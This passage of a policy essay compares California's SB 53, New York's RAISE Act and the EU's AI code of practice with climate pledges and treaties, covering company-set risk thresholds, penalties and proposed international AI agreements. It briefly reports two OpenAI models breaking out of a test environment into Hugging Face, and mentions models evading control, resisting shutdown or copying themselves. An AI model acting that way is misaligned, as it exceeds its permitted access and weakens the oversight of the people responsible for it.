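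New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a standard the developer did not set. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version in March 2026. The amended version does not include the ban. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, leaving them at $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

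Both laws state that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. The legislators were therefore mostly requiring companies to do what the leading ones did anyway. Barrett suspects that many treaties likewise mostly require countries to do what they would do anyway.

### What the state laws require

The main duties in California's SB 53 fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human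 oversight, or evading control.

Each large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it defines and tests its risk thresholds, but the law doesn't set those thresholds. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details. Every three months or so, it sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

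A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this wording. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office that developers pay for. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by then. On 17 November 2026 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027.

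These laws might not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes. States kept passing AI laws after the order, but Congress could override them, and by its own terms SB 53 gives way to federal law.

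### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to show that they comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not listed, so it has to show that it complies in another way.

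The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a provider divides each major risk into tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must cover capabilities the model has not reached. The provider explains why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, adds a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, an unredacted copy of the framework and a record of how and why the framework changes.

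CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide how much risk to accept, but must do so in advance. This is meant to stop a company from relaxing its standards just before a profitable release. The company can still revise its framework, but the code requires the framework to remain "state-of-the-art", which gives the AI Office grounds to object if a new version is weaker.

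The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can test models itself, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The staff is small for such strong powers. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting had asked for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese news outlet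 Yicai).

### One threshold under each set of rules

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what they could have done with tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to release such a model without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

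Under the Seoul commitments, OpenAI only promised not to release a "High" model without certain safeguards. If it includes the same threshold in the framework that California requires, and then releases such a model without those safeguards, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. New York will be able to do the same from January, and to seek up to $3 million for violations after the first.

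Suppose OpenAI instead changed the threshold to cover only new threats, so that helping novices make a known virus no longer counted. Both states would require it to publish the change and give a reason, but officials could not reject the new threshold. The law would not forbid OpenAI from justifying the change on the grounds that competitors had released similar models.

The EU is the only one of the three that gives officials some say over the threshold itself. OpenAI would have to explain why the new tier still kept the risk acceptable, and the AI Office could disagree, test the model and restrict its sale. The office could also ask how OpenAI measures "meaningful" assistance, since the code requires measurable tiers.

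### How the frameworks compare with climate pledges

| | National climate pledges | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit? | Each government | Each company | Each company, which must justify it to the AI Office |
| Can it be weakened? | The Paris Agreement mentions only strengthening, but has no penalty for weakening | Yes, with a published reason | Yes, if the risk remains acceptable |
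| Is there a common unit? | Mostly tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent | No | No |
| Do the limits add up to a shared goal? | Researchers can add them up, and they fall short | No shared goal | Each company must keep risk "acceptable", but there is no common figure |
| Who checks? | UN experts, who can't judge ambition | State officials, with no compulsory outside audit | The AI Office, which can test models |
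| What follows a breach? | No penalty for missing a target | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations in New York | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaking the AI Act |

UNEP can add up national pledges and calculate that they will leave emissions billions of tonnes too high. Nobody can calculate a similar gap for AI, because AI risk has no common unit.

If companies estimated their risks as probabilities, those estimates could be combined. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 9.6 per cent. If nine of them cut their own risk to 0.1 per cent, the total falls to about 1.9 per cent, and the tenth company accounts for more than half of it. If the tenth then becomes careless and its risk rises to 5 per cent, the total rises to about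 5.9 per cent, even though the other nine are still at 0.1 per cent.

The companies' thresholds mostly describe abilities, such as helping a novice, and don't give probabilities. The EU code asks providers to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but it accepts answers such as "moderate" or "critical". One company may therefore rate a risk "moderate" that another would rate "critical".

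Tests can't yet reliably measure the risk an AI model poses. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as accepting that its evaluations can't certify that a system is safe. It also describes a problem raised by the researcher Luca Righetti, that a model that can't answer difficult biology questions is probably no help in making a weapon, but one that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. In contrast, inspectors can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions fairly well from the fuel it burns.

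This uncertainty is the best argument for letting developers set the thresholds. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A legislator who had fixed a threshold in 2023 would probably have chosen badly. But the uncertainty doesn't justify removing the audits from SB 53, because an auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules without knowing what the rules should be.

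### Enforcing a company's own promises

The comparison with climate pledges fails on one important point, enforcement. A state can make a company keep to its framework because the company is subject to the state's courts, whereas no country or international body can make a government meet its NDC target.

A judge found Canada's Kyoto implementation act too unclear to enforce. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by listing a developer's failure to comply with its own framework as a violation.

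An early dispute showed how hard it may be to prove a violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model undermining human control. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said those safeguards were needed only for models that could also act alone over long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

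A company can thus benefit from ambiguity in the rules it writes. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a precise and demanding framework is easier to break than a vague one. Barrett made the same point about penalties in treaties.

The American penalties are too small to matter much by themselves. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.005 per cent, equivalent to $5 for somebody who earns $100,000. The EU's 3 per cent fine would be $600 million. A lawsuit could still hurt a company's reputation, and one bad release might involve several violations. But if a competitor is about to release a similar model, a few million dollars in penalties won't persuade a company to delay its own release.

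### How companies have changed their frameworks

Since 2025, companies have both strengthened and weakened their frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the list of dangerous abilities it tracks. It also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the decision.

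In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. About a week later it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution because it had not established whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. Google DeepMind expanded its framework in September 2025, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation and more material on models that might resist being shut down.

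Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its original policy's unilateral commitment to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready. The new version added regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping training while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone.

The argument resembles the Senate's objection to Kyoto, that the US would bear the cost of cutting emissions while China's continued to grow. It may be right, since if a careful company stops, less careful ones will carry on without it. But if every company reasons this way, none will stop, and a threshold that applies only when competitors respect it does little to limit what companies do.

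SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic changed its policy, but it did not prevent the change. Anthropic keeps a separate framework for complying with the California law. The state therefore may not be able to enforce a promise in a company's better-known voluntary policy.

### What happened to companies' climate targets

Companies have been setting their own climate targets for much longer than AI developers have been setting their own risk thresholds, and the deadlines for many of those targets have passed. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu traced 1,041 companies that had set emission targets for 2020. Of these, 633 (61 per cent) met their targets, 88 (8 per cent) missed them, and 320 (31 per cent) stopped reporting on them, so outsiders could not tell what had happened.

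When the companies announced the targets, their press coverage became more favourable and their environmental ratings improved. But Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction from the press, the rating firms or the stock market when companies missed their targets. Shareholders did not file more environmental proposals either.

The 61 per cent is hard to interpret, because a company can set a target it expects to meet anyway. The missing 31 per cent is more worrying, as is the lack of any consequence for failure. Investors and journalists had paid attention to the targets companies announced, but not to whether they met them.

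The AI laws deal with part of this problem. A large developer can't quietly drop its framework in California, because it must keep one on its website and explain any material change. Somebody still has to read the explanation and object. Unlike journalists and investors, regulators have a duty to do this, but without audits they will depend heavily on what companies and their employees tell them. SB 53 protects some employees who report violations.

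### A Paris Agreement for AI, or something stricter?

In Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio proposes an AI agreement modelled on the climate treaty's voluntary commitments, regular updates and broad participation. She thinks mistrust between the US and China also calls for the testing and verification found in nuclear treaties. Her agreement would have common definitions, shared thresholds for closer scrutiny and political bodies able to impose consequences. The Paris Agreement has no such bodies, and its parties never agreed on how to divide up emission cuts. Governments that rejected such terms for carbon dioxide might well reject them for AI.

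In *After Paris*, Jared Perlo (2025) draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He wrote it just after an AI summit in Paris whose declaration the US and Britain refused to sign. He calls the Paris climate agreement "meager" and complains that it took 21 years of conferences to reach. He wants governments to start discussing binding, enforceable AI agreements now, and perhaps to draft the text before they need it. He also warns them not to repeat the mistake of Kyoto's negotiators, who were too optimistic about what legislatures at home would ratify.

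Perlo accepts that the analogy has limits, because only a few countries, chiefly the US and China, control the most advanced AI. This should make free riding less of a problem. In the ten-country example, a country spends 5 units on a cut that brings 10 units of benefit, but it gets only 1 of those units itself. If two countries shared the benefit equally, each would get 5 units from its own cut, enough to cover the cost. But the US and China also see AI as a source of military power, so each may fear falling behind more than it values the shared benefit.

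Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty in which countries would agree on an amount of computing power above which AI development requires strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the companies' security, and an international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the threshold for oversight between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, well below the 10²⁶ in the American laws.

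Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Inspectors can measure it, and it depends on chips that only a few companies make. Governments could in principle deny those chips to countries outside a treaty, much as members of the Montreal Protocol refuse to sell CFCs to non-members. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. As programmers find more efficient methods, a model trained below a treaty's computing limit can do what once took far more computing power, so the parties would have to keep lowering the limit.

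They would also need to decide when to relax it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined eight earlier arms control and environmental agreements and found that none set conditions for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set out when development could safely continue. Finke would let a country leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed for a large data centre. The Paris Agreement requires a year's notice. Finke assumes that countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations, but Canada's exit from Kyoto suggests that this is not always enough.

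Others want to start with red lines, which ban particular uses or behaviour for everyone. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI scientists, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to agree on such bans by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. The bans could cover giving AI control of nuclear weapons and releasing systems that can copy themselves without human approval.

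Red lines avoid much of the problem of dividing up effort, because every country has the same duty. The EU already has some in its AI Act, which bans certain systems that manipulate people or score their social behaviour, whatever the developer's own framework allows. Bans like these are easiest to agree on when few companies want to do what they forbid. A ban on AI that improves itself without human direction would be much harder to negotiate, because some developers see such AI as the way to beat their competitors.

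### International talks in late 2026

Less than four weeks before the red-line campaign's deadline, governments had no such agreement. By 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call's text has no deadlines or common risk limits. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

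Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which nations would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would also cover independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

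Burnham plans to pursue the compact through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. Unlike the signatories of the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the US and China. But it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so either country could block the compact, or accept it and later ignore it.
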